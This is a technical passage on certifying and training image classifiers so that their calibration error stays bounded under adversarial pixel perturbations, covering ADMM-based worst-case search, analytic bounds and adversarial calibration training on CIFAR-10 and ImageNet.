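ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, handles several difficult constraints by giving each one its own copy of the variables. Each copy is easy to keep within its single constraint, and the method gradually brings the copies into agreement. Here q₁ is a copy of a kept in the box, q₂ is a copy of a kept on the sphere, and g is a copy of z kept within the confidence limits.

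The solver looks for a low value of

−‖E(z)ᵀa‖₁ + Σᵢ [λᵢᵀvᵢ + (ρᵢ/2) · ‖vᵢ‖²]

The first term is the calibration error with its sign reversed and without the factor 1/N. Each vᵢ measures how far the current point is from meeting one condition:

- v₁ = a − q₁ and v₂ = a − q₂ (a agrees with both of its copies)
- v₃ = Cᵀa − 1 (each prediction has one bin)
- v₄ = Kᵀa (no prediction is in a bin out of reach)
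- v₅ = z − g (z agrees with its copy)

The number ρᵢ sets the penalty for a violation. The multipliers λᵢ accumulate past violations, so a condition that stays unmet pulls harder and harder on the variables. Each round of the solver has six steps:

1. Move a a small distance in the direction that reduces the expression most steeply.
2. Do the same for z.
3. Set g to z + λ₅/ρ₅, and clip each entry to its confidence limits.
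4. Set q₁ to a + λ₁/ρ₁, and clip each entry to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Compute a + λ₂/ρ₂, move it along the line from the centre until it lies on the sphere, and store the result as q₂.
6. Add ρᵢ·vᵢ to each multiplier λᵢ.

The penalties also grow each round. One setting that worked across datasets starts every ρᵢ at 0.01 and raises it by 0.4% per round. Emde and colleagues stop the increase at 10, which takes about 1,730 rounds to reach. If the penalties are large too early, they outweigh the calibration error and the solver easily diverges.

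The starting point for a matters more than any other setting. Giving every bin an equal share of 1/M of each prediction works much better than starting each prediction in the bin where its confidence lies. In a test run with equal starting shares on 2,000 CIFAR-10 predictions, a had shifted towards particular bins after 500 rounds, and nearly all its entries were close to 0 or 1 after 3,000.

Emde and colleagues recommend running ADMM twice, starting z once from the unperturbed confidences and once from the Brier confidences, and keeping the larger result. The starting point has only a mild effect on ADMM.

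### Getting a usable answer

During a run, some values in a are fractions and the constraints hold only approximately, so the solver's expression is not yet an ECE. After each round, Emde and colleagues therefore project a copy of a and z onto the nearest point that meets all the constraints. Each prediction goes to the permitted bin with the largest share, and its confidence moves to the nearest permitted value. If the wrong prediction in the example has shares of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, it goes to the middle bin.

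The ECE of the projected point is a value that confidences within the bounds can actually produce. The approximate certified calibration error (ACCE) is the largest such value found. The solver often reaches it well before converging, so computing the ECE only at the end would miss it.

The computation in each round grows in proportion to N·M, the number of predictions times the number of bins, because the matrices are almost all zeros. With 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, C has 735 million entries, but only 105,000 are ones. A run of this size took less than two minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and every run converged within 3,000 rounds.

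Theory does not guarantee this good behaviour. Wu and Ghanem prove that their version reaches a local optimum, though not necessarily the global one, for quadratic objectives with linear constraints. They also solve the equivalent of the first step exactly, whereas Emde and colleagues approximate it with one small update.

Emde and colleagues cite *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Wang, Yin and Zeng, 2015) for the use of ADMM on nonconvex problems. That paper proves convergence for a broad class of such problems and gives a small example on which ADMM finds the solution while an older, related method diverges. According to the paper, ADMM can fail without suitable conditions. The convergence proof requires, among other conditions, that any term linking variables that ADMM updates separately have a smoothly changing slope. The calibration error links a and z,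 and its slope changes abruptly whenever a bin switches from overconfident to underconfident, so the proof does not cover this problem and the evidence that the solver works here is experimental.

### The differentiable calibration error

A natural alternative is to replace the ECE with a smooth approximation and maximize that by gradient ascent. In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) had already developed such an approximation for use in training. They used it to tune label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1 for the right class. The network learns from one set of images, while the amount of smoothing is adjusted to reduce the calibration error on another. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the ECE of an 18-layer residual network from 4.23% to 1.37%.

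Their differentiable calibration error replaces two operations that have no useful gradient. It approximates the accuracy with a smooth estimate of the true class's rank, and it divides each prediction among the bins instead of putting it in one. Emde and colleagues need only the second replacement, since the certified labels fix which predictions are correct. They also change the confidences to maximize the error rather than minimize it.

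For M bins with inner edges β₁ to β_(M−1), the share of a prediction with confidence z that goes to bin i is proportional to

exp((i·z − β₁ − … − β_(i−1)) / τ)

Lowering the temperature τ makes the bins sharper. In the example with edges at 1/3 and 2/3, a confidence of 0.65 lies just inside the middle bin. At τ = 0.01, 84% of the prediction goes to the middle bin and 16% to the top one. At τ = 0.001, almost all of it goes to the middle bin. Emde and colleagues start the search at τ = 0.01 and slowly lower it to about 0.000001, where the smooth measure usually differs from the ordinary ECE by less than 0.000001.

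Smoothing the jumps in the ECE does not remove local maxima that are lower than the global maximum. Suppose the search in the two-prediction example starts from the Brier confidences, 0.70 for the correct prediction and 0.75 for the wrong one. The top bin is overconfident overall, so once the bins are sharp, raising either confidence increases the ECE. The wrong prediction is already at its limit, but the correct one rises to 0.95, where the search stops with an ECE of 0.35.

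If the search instead starts from 0.85 and 0.65, the two predictions are in different bins. The correct one falls to 0.70, the wrong one settles just below 2/3, and the ECE approaches 0.483. (The starting ECE here is already 0.40, well above the 0.225 of the Brier confidences. An attack aimed at the Brier score can therefore leave the ECE lower than it was before.)

The experiments showed the same dependence on the starting point, on a much larger scale. Emde and colleagues tried starting from the unperturbed confidences, the Brier confidences and two kinds of random values, and none was best in every case. The choice of starting point usually explained over 95% of the variation in the results, far more than the learning rate or the schedule for τ.

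### Comparing the three methods

Emde and colleagues compared ADMM with the differentiable calibration error and with the plain ECE of the Brier confidences. They used the same networks, mean bound and sampling settings as in their first CBS experiments. The ImageNet tests again started from 500 images, but the CIFAR-10 tests used only 2,000 images with certified labels. All three methods used the same intervals, so a higher calibration error means a better search.

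The first step was a search for good settings at a selection of noise levels and radii. For each combination, the search ran between 259 and 1,560 trials with ADMM, depending on its running time, and 2,000 with the differentiable calibration error. The search took about 400 GPU-hours. The best results from the differentiable calibration error were higher than the ECE of the Brier confidences, and the best ADMM results were higher still.

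A more informative test used the same ADMM settings for every combination. ADMM did at least as well as the best of the 2,000 trials of the differentiable calibration error in 17 of 19 cases, so its advantage does not come from more tuning.

On a finer grid of radii, with one configuration chosen for each method, ADMM again gave higher results than the differentiable calibration error, by up to about 0.2. A difference this large could make an unsafe classifier look acceptable, for example if the weaker search finds a worst-case error of 0.3 when 0.5 is possible.

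All three methods give nearly the same value at large radii. Emde and colleagues conjecture that the worst cases for the ECE and the Brier score become the same once the confidence intervals are wide enough. If so, the computationally intensive search matters most at small and medium radii, where certificates are also most useful.

The experiments used only bins of equal width. The program could also be adapted to bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, but this was not tested because of limitations in the differentiable baseline.

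### Values of the ACCE

The ICLR paper gives exact figures for three of the ImageNet networks whose certified Brier scores appear above. The figures use the CDF bound, and each is the largest result from 16 ADMM runs with different settings.

| Noise level σ | R = 0.05 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.158 | 0.502 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.363 | 0.542 | – | – |
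| 1.0 | 0.132 | 0.325 | 0.380 | 0.568 | 0.809 |

Always reporting a confidence of 0.5, the baseline used for the CBS, can never give an ECE above 0.5. Compared with this baseline, the network with σ = 0.25 already has no useful protection at radius 0.5, while the network with σ = 1.0 still has some at radius 1.0.

At radius 0.05, the network with σ = 1.0 has the lowest ACCE but the highest CBS. Its certified accuracy is only 42.8%, compared with 66.0% for σ = 0.25, and an inaccurate network can still have a low ECE if its confidences are suitably low. However, the differences in ACCE at this radius are small for a sample of at most 500 images, and the order is reversed on CIFAR-10, where one network with σ = 0.12 has an ACCE of 0.111 at radius 0.05 and one with σ = 1.0 has 0.246.

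### An exact search for 15 bins

The comparison shows that ADMM finds more harmful confidences than two other approximate methods, but it does not show how close ADMM comes to the program's true maximum. With only 15 bins, another method can compute that maximum exactly, but Emde and colleagues do not use it.

Once each bin is labeled underconfident or overconfident, each prediction can be assigned to a bin independently of the others. In an underconfident bin, a prediction contributes cₙ − zₙₘ, which is largest at the lower confidence limit. In an overconfident bin, it contributes zₙₘ − cₙ, which is largest at the upper limit. Assigning each prediction to the bin where it contributes most and adding up the contributions gives the total for that pattern of labels.

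The maximum of the program is the highest total over all sign patterns, divided by N. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative, so choosing the best sign for every bin gives the same result as taking absolute values.

In the two-prediction example, the predictions can reach only the middle and top bins, so there are four patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence to check. If the middle bin is overconfident and the top bin underconfident, the correct prediction contributes 0.30 and the wrong one 0.667, for a total of 0.967. No other pattern gives a total above 0.70, so the maximum ECE is half of 0.967, or 0.483.

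Fifteen bins have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns. For 7,000 predictions, checking them all takes about 3.4 billion simple operations, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The work doubles with every additional bin, so the method would be impractical at 50 bins. ADMM would still run, because its computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of bins. The method also does not carry over directly to training, where the search has to change the images themselves instead of choosing confidences from known intervals.

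## What the approximate certificate does and does not guarantee

Nobody has proved that the ACCE is an upper bound on the CCE, the true worst case, although the name ACCE suggests a guarantee. The confidence intervals may allow values that no real perturbation can produce, so the maximum ECE within them is at least as large as the CCE. But the solver may not find that maximum, so the ACCE can be smaller than it. The ACCE can therefore be larger or smaller than the CCE.

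In the earlier pair of predictions, the confidence bounds are 0.70 to 0.95 for the correct one and 0.60 to 0.75 for the wrong one. The program's maximum is 0.483, but a weak search might stop at 0.35. If real perturbations can move the correct prediction's confidence only between 0.80 and 0.88 and the wrong one's only between 0.68 and 0.72, the CCE is 0.30, so 0.35 is too high. If they can also lower the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.65, the CCE is 0.43 and 0.35 is too low.

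Emde and colleagues accurately call the ACCE an "empirical, approximate certificate", although the caption of their first figure describes it as an upper bound. In their proof, they equate the search over confidences with the search over perturbed images, and they note that this equality assumes a tight certificate. The bounds assume the worst possible base classifier, which a real network rarely resembles, so the equality should be an inequality.

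The inequality holds in the direction a guarantee needs, so the solver is the only reason the ACCE is not a proven bound. For 15 bins, the exact search over sign patterns solves this problem, and its result is an upper bound on the CCE, apart from sampling error in the intervals.

### A bound for every choice of bins

A looser upper bound needs no search at all. Emde and colleagues do not state it, but it follows in two steps from writing the ECE as a sum of gaps:

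(1/N) · Σₘ |Σₙ (cₙ − zₙ)| ≤ (1/N) · Σₙ |cₙ − zₙ| ≤ √((1/N) · Σₙ (cₙ − zₙ)²)

The left side is the ECE, with the inner sum over the predictions in bin m. The middle expression is the mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness, and the last is the square root of the Brier score. The first inequality holds because gaps of opposite sign within a bin can cancel in the ECE but not in the mean absolute gap. The second holds because a mean never exceeds the root mean square.

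The Brier confidences maximize every absolute gap at once. For all confidences within the intervals, therefore,

ECE ≤ (1/N) · Σₙ [cₙ(1 − lₙ) + (1 − cₙ)uₙ] ≤ √CBS

For the three predictions used earlier to illustrate the CBS, the worst mean gap is 0.48 and the square root of the CBS is 0.55. Neither bound depends on the binning, so both hold for 15 bins or 50, and for bins of equal width or equal count.

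The mean gap is the better bound, but computing it takes the individual intervals. The root of the CBS can be read off published results. For the ImageNet network that Emde and colleagues tested with σ = 1.0 and training attacks of size 2, the figures are:

| Radius R | ACCE | √CBS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.444 | 0.312 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.477 | 0.152 |
| 1.0 | 0.380 | 0.521 | 0.141 |
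| 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.635 | 0.067 |
| 3.0 | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.005 |

The program's maximum lies between the ACCE and the root of the CBS in every row. At radius 3.0, the solver's result is therefore within 0.005 of the maximum. At radius 0.05, the maximum could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.44, so the bound is of little use there.

The bound is loose at small radii because a perfectly calibrated classifier can still have a large mean gap between confidence and correctness. If every confidence is 0.8 and 80% of the predictions are right, the ECE is 0, but the mean gap is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the square root of the Brier score is 0.40.

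### Why the searches agree at large radii

The first inequality becomes an equality when no bin contains both right and wrong predictions, because all the gaps in a bin then have the same sign and don't cancel. If the Brier confidences put right and wrong predictions in separate bins, their ECE equals the worst mean gap. No other confidences within the intervals can give a higher ECE, so the Brier confidences maximize both the ECE and the Brier score.

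This separation becomes likely as the radius grows, because the confidences of correct predictions can fall towards 0 and those of wrong predictions can rise towards 1. This explains why the three search methods agree at large radii. The argument also proves Emde and colleagues' conjecture that the two worst cases coincide, at least for unbounded confidences and two or more bins, since the confidence of every correct prediction can then go to 0 and that of every wrong one to 1.

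The separation also means that no smaller bound could hold for every choice of bins. When the intervals have some width, sufficiently narrow bins can always separate right from wrong predictions, with tiny shifts in confidence if necessary. The program's maximum then gets arbitrarily close to the worst mean gap.

### Inputs without a certified label

The CCE covers only inputs whose labels the smoothed classifier can certify at the chosen radius. Let q be their share of the dataset. Each remaining input has a gap of at most 1, so with fixed bins

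ECE of the whole dataset ≤ q · CCE + (1 − q)

The bound assumes that the system still returns a label and a confidence for the remaining inputs. The bound is pessimistic, so a failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists.

Even so, the second term can dominate. If we treat the ACCE of 0.380 at radius 1.0 for the ImageNet network in the table as the CCE, the bound for the whole dataset drops below 0.5 only when q exceeds 81%. A constant confidence of 0.5 already guarantees a bound of 0.5. The network's certified accuracy at that radius is 35.8%, so q could exceed 81% only if more of its certified labels were wrong than right.

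Results at different radii also describe different sets of images, because the less stable images can no longer be certified as the radius grows. Emde and colleagues checked the effect on CIFAR-10 by following only the images they could certify at every radius shown. This fixed group had a much lower CBS than the full set of certifiable images, and its CBS rose little at small and medium radii. A low ACCE or CBS may therefore mean only that the difficult images are missing, so the share q should be reported next to it.

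### False certificates across a dataset

At α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 images can produce up to ten false certificates on average. Certified calibration needs two certificates per image, one for the label and one for the confidence, so the average can reach 20. The worst-case figure for the dataset assumes that all of these certificates hold.

The standard correction uses the union bound, under which the probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.001 equally among 20,000 certificates allows each one 0.00000005, so all of them hold at once with probability at least 99.9%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* makes the same adjustment when it estimates risks from many noisy copies of each calibration image.

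The repair loosens the bounds only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies, it increases the correction in the CDF bound from 0.0062 to 0.0094. In the running example, where half the scores are 0.8 and half are near 1, the lower limit at R = σ drops from 0.78 to 0.76. The largest certifiable label radius shrinks from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

A dataset-wide bound can also be widened to allow for a few failures, meaning predictions outside their certified limits. With fixed bins, each failure can raise the ECE at most 2/N above the program's maximum, because it can add up to 1/N to the error in its new bin and stop cancelling up to 1/N in its old one. If 20 failures are expected among 10,000 images, the chance of more than 40 is below 0.1%. Adding 0.008 to the bound covers up to 40 failures without changing α.

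*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* goes further and replaces the guarantee for each input with an average guarantee across inputs. A fast test, tuned on unlabelled images, accepts or rejects each label, and the method limits how often the test accepts a label that an attack has changed. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, with a permitted rate of 5%, the test accepted 56.1% of images, using one network run per image. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1%, using 1,950 runs per certificate. A rate of 5% could add up to 0.10 to a bound on the ECE. The test also provides no confidence intervals, so it could replace only the half of certified calibration that concerns labels.

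### Votes and averages can disagree

Emde and colleagues take the label from the votes but the confidence from the largest averaged score. The label certificate covers only the vote, so a perturbation can leave the voted label unchanged while another class overtakes the original one in the averages, in which case the confidence refers to a different class from the label.

For example, suppose "cat" scores 0.51 on 99% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, and "dog" gets the remaining score. "Cat" wins 99% of the votes, which certifies the label up to a radius of 2.3σ. Its average score is 0.505. For a perturbation of size σ, the CDF bound puts the average for "cat" between 0.46 and 0.51. In the worst case, the share of copies on which "cat" scores 0 grows from 1% to 9%. "Cat" still wins the vote, but its average falls to 0.46 and the average for "dog" rises to 0.54, so the largest averaged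 score exceeds the supposed upper limit of 0.51.

Defining the confidence as the average score of the class with the most votes ensures that both certificates refer to the same class. However, another class may occasionally have a higher average score than the predicted one.

### The estimate and the true calibration error

The ACCE concerns the ECE of one sample of inputs, as Emde and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest adding confidence intervals in future work. The true calibration error is the gap between each confidence level and the actual chance of being right at that level, averaged over the whole population of inputs.

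The sample estimate can be too low because errors cancel within a bin, or too high because of random variation. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 500 predictions, spread evenly over 15 bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.05. The ImageNet results use at most 500 images, and the ACCEs at radius 0.05 lie between 0.13 and 0.16, so sampling noise could account for a noticeable part of these values.

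Without further assumptions, more data does not solve the problem of estimating calibration error. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, study binary classifiers and the curve that gives the true chance of a positive label at each score. They cite a proof that even if this curve is continuous, it can be too irregular for any estimator to work. They give two ways to obtain an upper bound on calibration error that holds with a stated probability.

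The first method assumes a limit on the curve's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. If a higher score always means a higher chance of a positive label, this sum is at most 1. The method fits a step function to one part of the data, measures the distance between scores and steps on another part, and adds corrections for everything the fit could have missed.

The second method makes the assumption true by adding a small random amount to each score. For any classifier, noise of scale h smooths the curve so that its slope cannot exceed 1/(2h). Noise of scale 1/64 hardly affected how well three classifiers of text and images ranked their inputs.

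Ciosek and colleagues compared these methods with the binned ECE on four artificial problems with known answers. The binned ECE did very well on three of them, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data it used. The certified methods worked on all four, but even the best one needed about ten million samples to come within one or two percentage points of the true calibration error. That is about a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images.

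These methods measure a classifier on data as it arrives, so they do not cover every possible attack. An attacker could also break the first assumption by alternating right and wrong predictions as confidence rises (right at 0.81, wrong at 0.82, right at 0.83 and so on), which can make the curve jump between 0 and 1 from each prediction to the next.

The mean-gap bound does carry over to the population, with no assumption about the curve. Among inputs with the same confidence, the difference between average correctness and confidence cannot exceed the average absolute gap. The true calibration error is therefore at most the population's mean gap, which the intervals limit for any perturbations within the radius. Each certified input contributes one number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For 99.9% confidence, it adds 0.083 to the sample's worst mean gap with 500 certified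 inputs and 0.019 with 10,000. This gives a valid upper bound on the true worst-case error over certifiable inputs, provided that the certified inputs are a random sample of them and the certificates hold. The bound is still as loose at small radii as before.

(*CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical images, also adds a statistical correction, to bin-by-bin bounds that it derives from estimated slopes of the confidence.)

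### A tiny change can make the ECE jump

The definition of the ECE itself causes part of the trouble. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one with label 0 and one with label 1. A classifier that gives both a score of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 1/2 − ε for the first and 1/2 + ε for the second, the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 1/2 − ε, however small ε is.

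Binning moves the jump to the bin edges but does not remove it. With an odd number of equal-width bins, 1/2 lies inside the middle bin, so the two errors cancel and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, 1/2 is a bin edge, so the two inputs fall in different bins and the binned ECE is almost 1/2.

A worst-case search can find small changes in confidence that move predictions into different bins and make the ECE jump. Suppose all confidences are 0.9, 90% of the predictions are correct, and each prediction has the same scores as in the running example, half at 0.8 and half near 1. At radius 0.5σ, the CDF bound allows confidences between 0.862 and 0.938. With 15 bins, lowering the confidence of the correct predictions to 0.862 and raising that of the wrong ones to 0.938 puts the two groups in different bins. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.138 + 0.1 × 0.938 ≈ 0.22, although no confidence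 has changed by more than 0.04.

Błasiok and colleagues propose a measure without this defect, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. The distance in their two-input example is at most ε, because changing both scores back to 1/2 makes the classifier perfectly calibrated.

If an attack changes the confidences by 0.04 on average, the distance from calibration can rise by at most 0.04. Certifying this distance would therefore not require an integer program. The upper bound would be the distance before the attack plus the average of each prediction's largest possible shift, which is the larger of uₙ − zₙ and zₙ − lₙ. In the example with confidence 0.9, this bound is 0.04.

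The starting distance is hard to measure because it depends on which inputs receive which scores. Błasiok and colleagues prove that scores and labels alone cannot determine it. The same scores and labels can be consistent with a distance of α or of only about 2α², where α is a small number, not a failure probability.

Smooth calibration error is a substitute that a linear program can compute from scores and labels. It is the largest average of w(z)·(c − z) over weight functions w whose values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. Without the slope limit, w could be −1 at one confidence and +1 right next to it, and the result would be the ordinary calibration error. With the limit, neighbouring confidences must have similar weights, so opposite errors at those confidences mostly cancel. In the two-input example, the smooth error is about ε/2.

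The expression w(z)·(c − z) changes at most twice as fast as z, so an average shift of 0.04 in confidence can raise the smooth calibration error by at most 0.08. This bound also makes the smooth calibration error easy to certify from confidence intervals.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) offers a version closer to current practice. It averages the gaps of predictions with similar confidences, using Gaussian weights, and the size of the error determines how widely it averages. The method applies directly to the confidence of a multi-class prediction. In the paper's illustration, the binned ECE is 0.161 and the smooth ECE is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

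Existing binned results can also be adapted to bound the distance from calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show that this distance is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width. With 15 equal bins, adding 0.067 to the program's exact maximum would therefore give an upper bound on the distance under attack for the inputs in the sample.

A smooth measure can be small even when an attack does real harm. In the example with confidence 0.9, the attack leaves every right prediction at 0.862 and every wrong one at 0.938. Someone who acts only on confidences above 0.9 would then act on all the wrong predictions and none of the right ones. The distance from calibration is still at most 0.04, while the ECE is 0.22, which is large enough to show a problem. For decisions with a fixed threshold, the bounds on individual confidences are more informative than either measure.

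### Attacks that the certificate does not cover

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate does not show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. If an attacker has already moved an image well into the wrong class, that image may still have a valid certificate.

Certified calibration avoids part of this objection because it starts from a test set with known labels and, presumably, unmodified images. A deployed system has neither, so the worst-case figure applies to it only if its original inputs resemble the test set and every attack stays within the radius.

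The second condition excludes some simple changes. Cullen and colleagues mention rotations and shifts of the image, which are unlikely to fall within a limit on perturbation size. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting a 224 × 224 colour photograph sideways by one pixel produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 19, whereas the largest radius in the ImageNet results is 3.

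Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where no successful perturbation exists, and they recommend restricting access to the certificates. Confidence intervals would add to this risk, since a wide interval suggests that the prediction's confidence may be easy to change. They are more concerned that operators who believe in a guarantee may drop other protections.

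If the attacker really is limited to radius R, the calibration error on a labelled test set cannot exceed a bound proven for that set, whichever attack is used. Their conclusion that only the absence of a certificate is currently reliably informative in practice is therefore too strong for such figures.

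## Training classifiers for better certified calibration, 2024–2025

The networks in the previous sections were not trained to stay calibrated under attack. The same certification methods can give lower worst-case figures for a network whose confidences change less under attack, or whose wrong predictions are less confident. In the ICLR version of their paper, Emde and colleagues proposed a way to train such networks that builds on SmoothAdv, the training method Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019.

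### SmoothAdv

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues first perturb each training image to make it harder, then train on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Their attack looks for the perturbation γ that maximises

−log E[f_y(x + γ + noise)], subject to ‖γ‖₂ ≤ ε

where f_y is the base classifier's score for the true class and E is the average over the noise. The logarithm stands outside the average, so the attack lowers the average score, which is the smoothed classifier's own score.

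Cohen and colleagues tried averaging the logarithms of the scores instead of taking the logarithm of the average score, and found the resulting attack ineffective. Suppose the true class scores 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.001 raises the average loss (the negative logarithm of the score) to 3.5 but leaves the average score at 0.45. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.5 raises the average loss only to 1.5 but reduces the average score to 0.30. An attack on the average loss therefore mainly lowers scores on copies that the classifier already gets wrong.

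During SmoothAdv training, the attack estimates the average score from one to eight noisy copies of each image, and the network then learns from those same copies. The guarantee comes only from running the usual certification procedure on the finished network. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably weaker certificates.

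### SmoothMix

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) argue that overconfident regions take up space near an image and so shrink its certified radius. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images on a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5. On the original images, the true class won 66.4% of the votes on average. After perturbations of size 3, it won 14.2% and the strongest wrong class won 71.8%. The classifier was more certain about the attacked images than about the originals, even though some of the attacked images no longer clearly showed anything.

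SmoothMix runs the attack on a training image for several steps, with no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, then trains on a blend of the original and attacked images. If the attacked image makes up a share λ of the blend, the target is 1 − λ times the smoothed scores of the original plus λ times equal scores for all classes. With ten classes, λ = 0.4 and an original score of 0.9 for "cat", the target for "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The method keeps λ below one half because the attacked image may really look like another class, in which case equal scores would be the wrong target.

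On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, one version of SmoothMix reached 25.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, compared with 19.5% for SmoothAdv, but only 61.8% at radius 0, compared with 65.3%. The average certified radius, Jeong and colleagues' main summary metric, rose from 0.684 to 0.737. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is correct on every cat image, and no perturbation changes its answer. They also found that training methods which raise the average consistently reduce robustness on hard images.

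The experiments in the SmoothMix paper measure accuracy and radius. They do not test whether predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, although the paper's title calls its classifiers "confidence-calibrated".

### Training on calibration attacks

Adversarial calibration training (ACT) keeps the two stages of SmoothAdv but changes the attack's objective. Emde and colleagues first search for perturbations of size at most ε that make calibration as bad as possible, then update the network's weights to reduce cross-entropy on the perturbed images. Cross-entropy remains the training loss because a poor classifier can also have a low calibration error. For example, a network that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, no matter how inaccurate it is.

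The attack in Brier-ACT maximises the Brier score and can treat each image separately, as SmoothAdv does. For most images, the two attacks hardly differ. When a prediction is right, the confidence is the true class's score, and lowering it increases both the cross-entropy and the top-label Brier score, so the same perturbation maximises both until the predicted label changes. The attacks can differ when the prediction is wrong. If the true class is "dog" and the scores are 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox", SmoothAdv lowers the score for "dog", while the Brier attack raises the score for "cat".

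ACCE-ACT attacks the calibration error of a whole batch. It uses the mixed-integer program from the certification method, but the solver now changes the images themselves, so every confidence it considers is one that the network really produces. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and give each prediction an equal share of every bin.
2. Estimate the smoothed confidences from a few noisy copies of each image.
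3. In the first round only, record which predictions are right and use the mean bound to work out which bins each one can reach.
4. Move every image a small step in the direction that increases the calibration error, and shrink any perturbation that exceeds ε.
5. Update the bin shares and the solver's multipliers.
6. Repeat from step 2, for up to 20 rounds in all, then update the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the perturbed images.

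The direction in step 4 depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a bin holds three predictions with confidence 0.8, and only one is right. The bin is overconfident, so raising any of the three confidences increases the ECE, even if the prediction is the right one. SmoothAdv would lower the right prediction's confidence. The attack can therefore make some training images easier, which no attack on individual images would do.

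This is also why ACCE-ACT needs large batches. Emde and colleagues used 2,048 images per batch on CIFAR-10, compared with 256 for Brier-ACT. If 256 predictions are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 17, and chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 0.08. With 2,048 predictions, that ECE falls to 0.03, so the attack has less noise to exploit.

The solver adds little running time. ACCE-ACT was 3.4% slower than SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% slower on ImageNet. Both methods spend most of their time computing how the confidences depend on the pixels, which takes 40 forward and backward passes per image with ten attack steps and four noisy copies. Computing the bin shares takes only a few fast operations on sparse matrices.

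### Results on CIFAR-10

Emde and colleagues used ACT to fine-tune existing networks. They certified 22 SmoothAdv networks published by Salman and colleagues, and chose seven of them as starting points. They trained 16 versions of each with Brier-ACT and 16 with ACCE-ACT for ten passes through the data, varying settings such as the learning rate and attack strength. They computed each ACCE as in the earlier ImageNet results.

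The comparison at each radius includes only networks whose certified accuracy is within three percentage points of the highest achieved by any network. The table gives the lowest ACCE and the lowest certified Brier score (CBS) that each method achieved among these networks. The "fine-tuned" column is a control in which the seven networks had ten more passes of SmoothAdv with Brier-ACT's 16 settings. All figures are percentages, so a CBS of 25 means 0.25.

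| Measure | Radius | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv | Fine-tuned SmoothAdv | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCE | 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.90 | 9.99 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| ACCE | 0.2 | 74–78 | 27.83 | 27.15 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
| ACCE | 0.5 | 56–59 | 49.30 | 42.72 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| ACCE | 1.0 | 35–38 | 56.36 | 51.71 | 52.13 | 47.08 |
| CBS | 0.05 | 83–86 | 8.70 | 8.09 | 8.10 | 8.82 |
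| CBS | 0.2 | 74–78 | 10.94 | 10.12 | 10.20 | 10.73 |
| CBS | 0.5 | 56–59 | 28.88 | 20.86 | 19.38 | 20.94 |
| CBS | 1.0 | 35–38 | 36.25 | 31.89 | 32.54 | 24.87 |

At the two smallest radii, all the methods are within about one point of each other. At radius 1.0, ACCE-ACT lowers the ACCE by 9.3 points and the CBS by 11.4. It is also the only method at that radius that does better than a constant confidence of 0.5, which gives an ACCE of 50% and a CBS of 25%, though its CBS is only slightly better.

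Much of the improvement comes from training for longer. At radius 1.0, the control, fine-tuning with plain SmoothAdv, lowers the ACCE by 4.7 points, half of ACCE-ACT's reduction. At radius 0.5, it lowers the ACCE by 6.6 points, compared with 7.1 for ACCE-ACT and 8.0 for Brier-ACT. The control also does slightly better than Brier-ACT at radius 1.0, as one might expect if their attacks mostly find the same perturbations.

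The remaining 4.6 points at radius 1.0 may not all be due to the calibration attack either. ACCE-ACT used batches eight times as large as the control's, and it used up to 20 attack steps where the control used one or four. SmoothAdv with the same batch size and number of steps as ACCE-ACT would be a fairer control.

### Choosing the best of many networks

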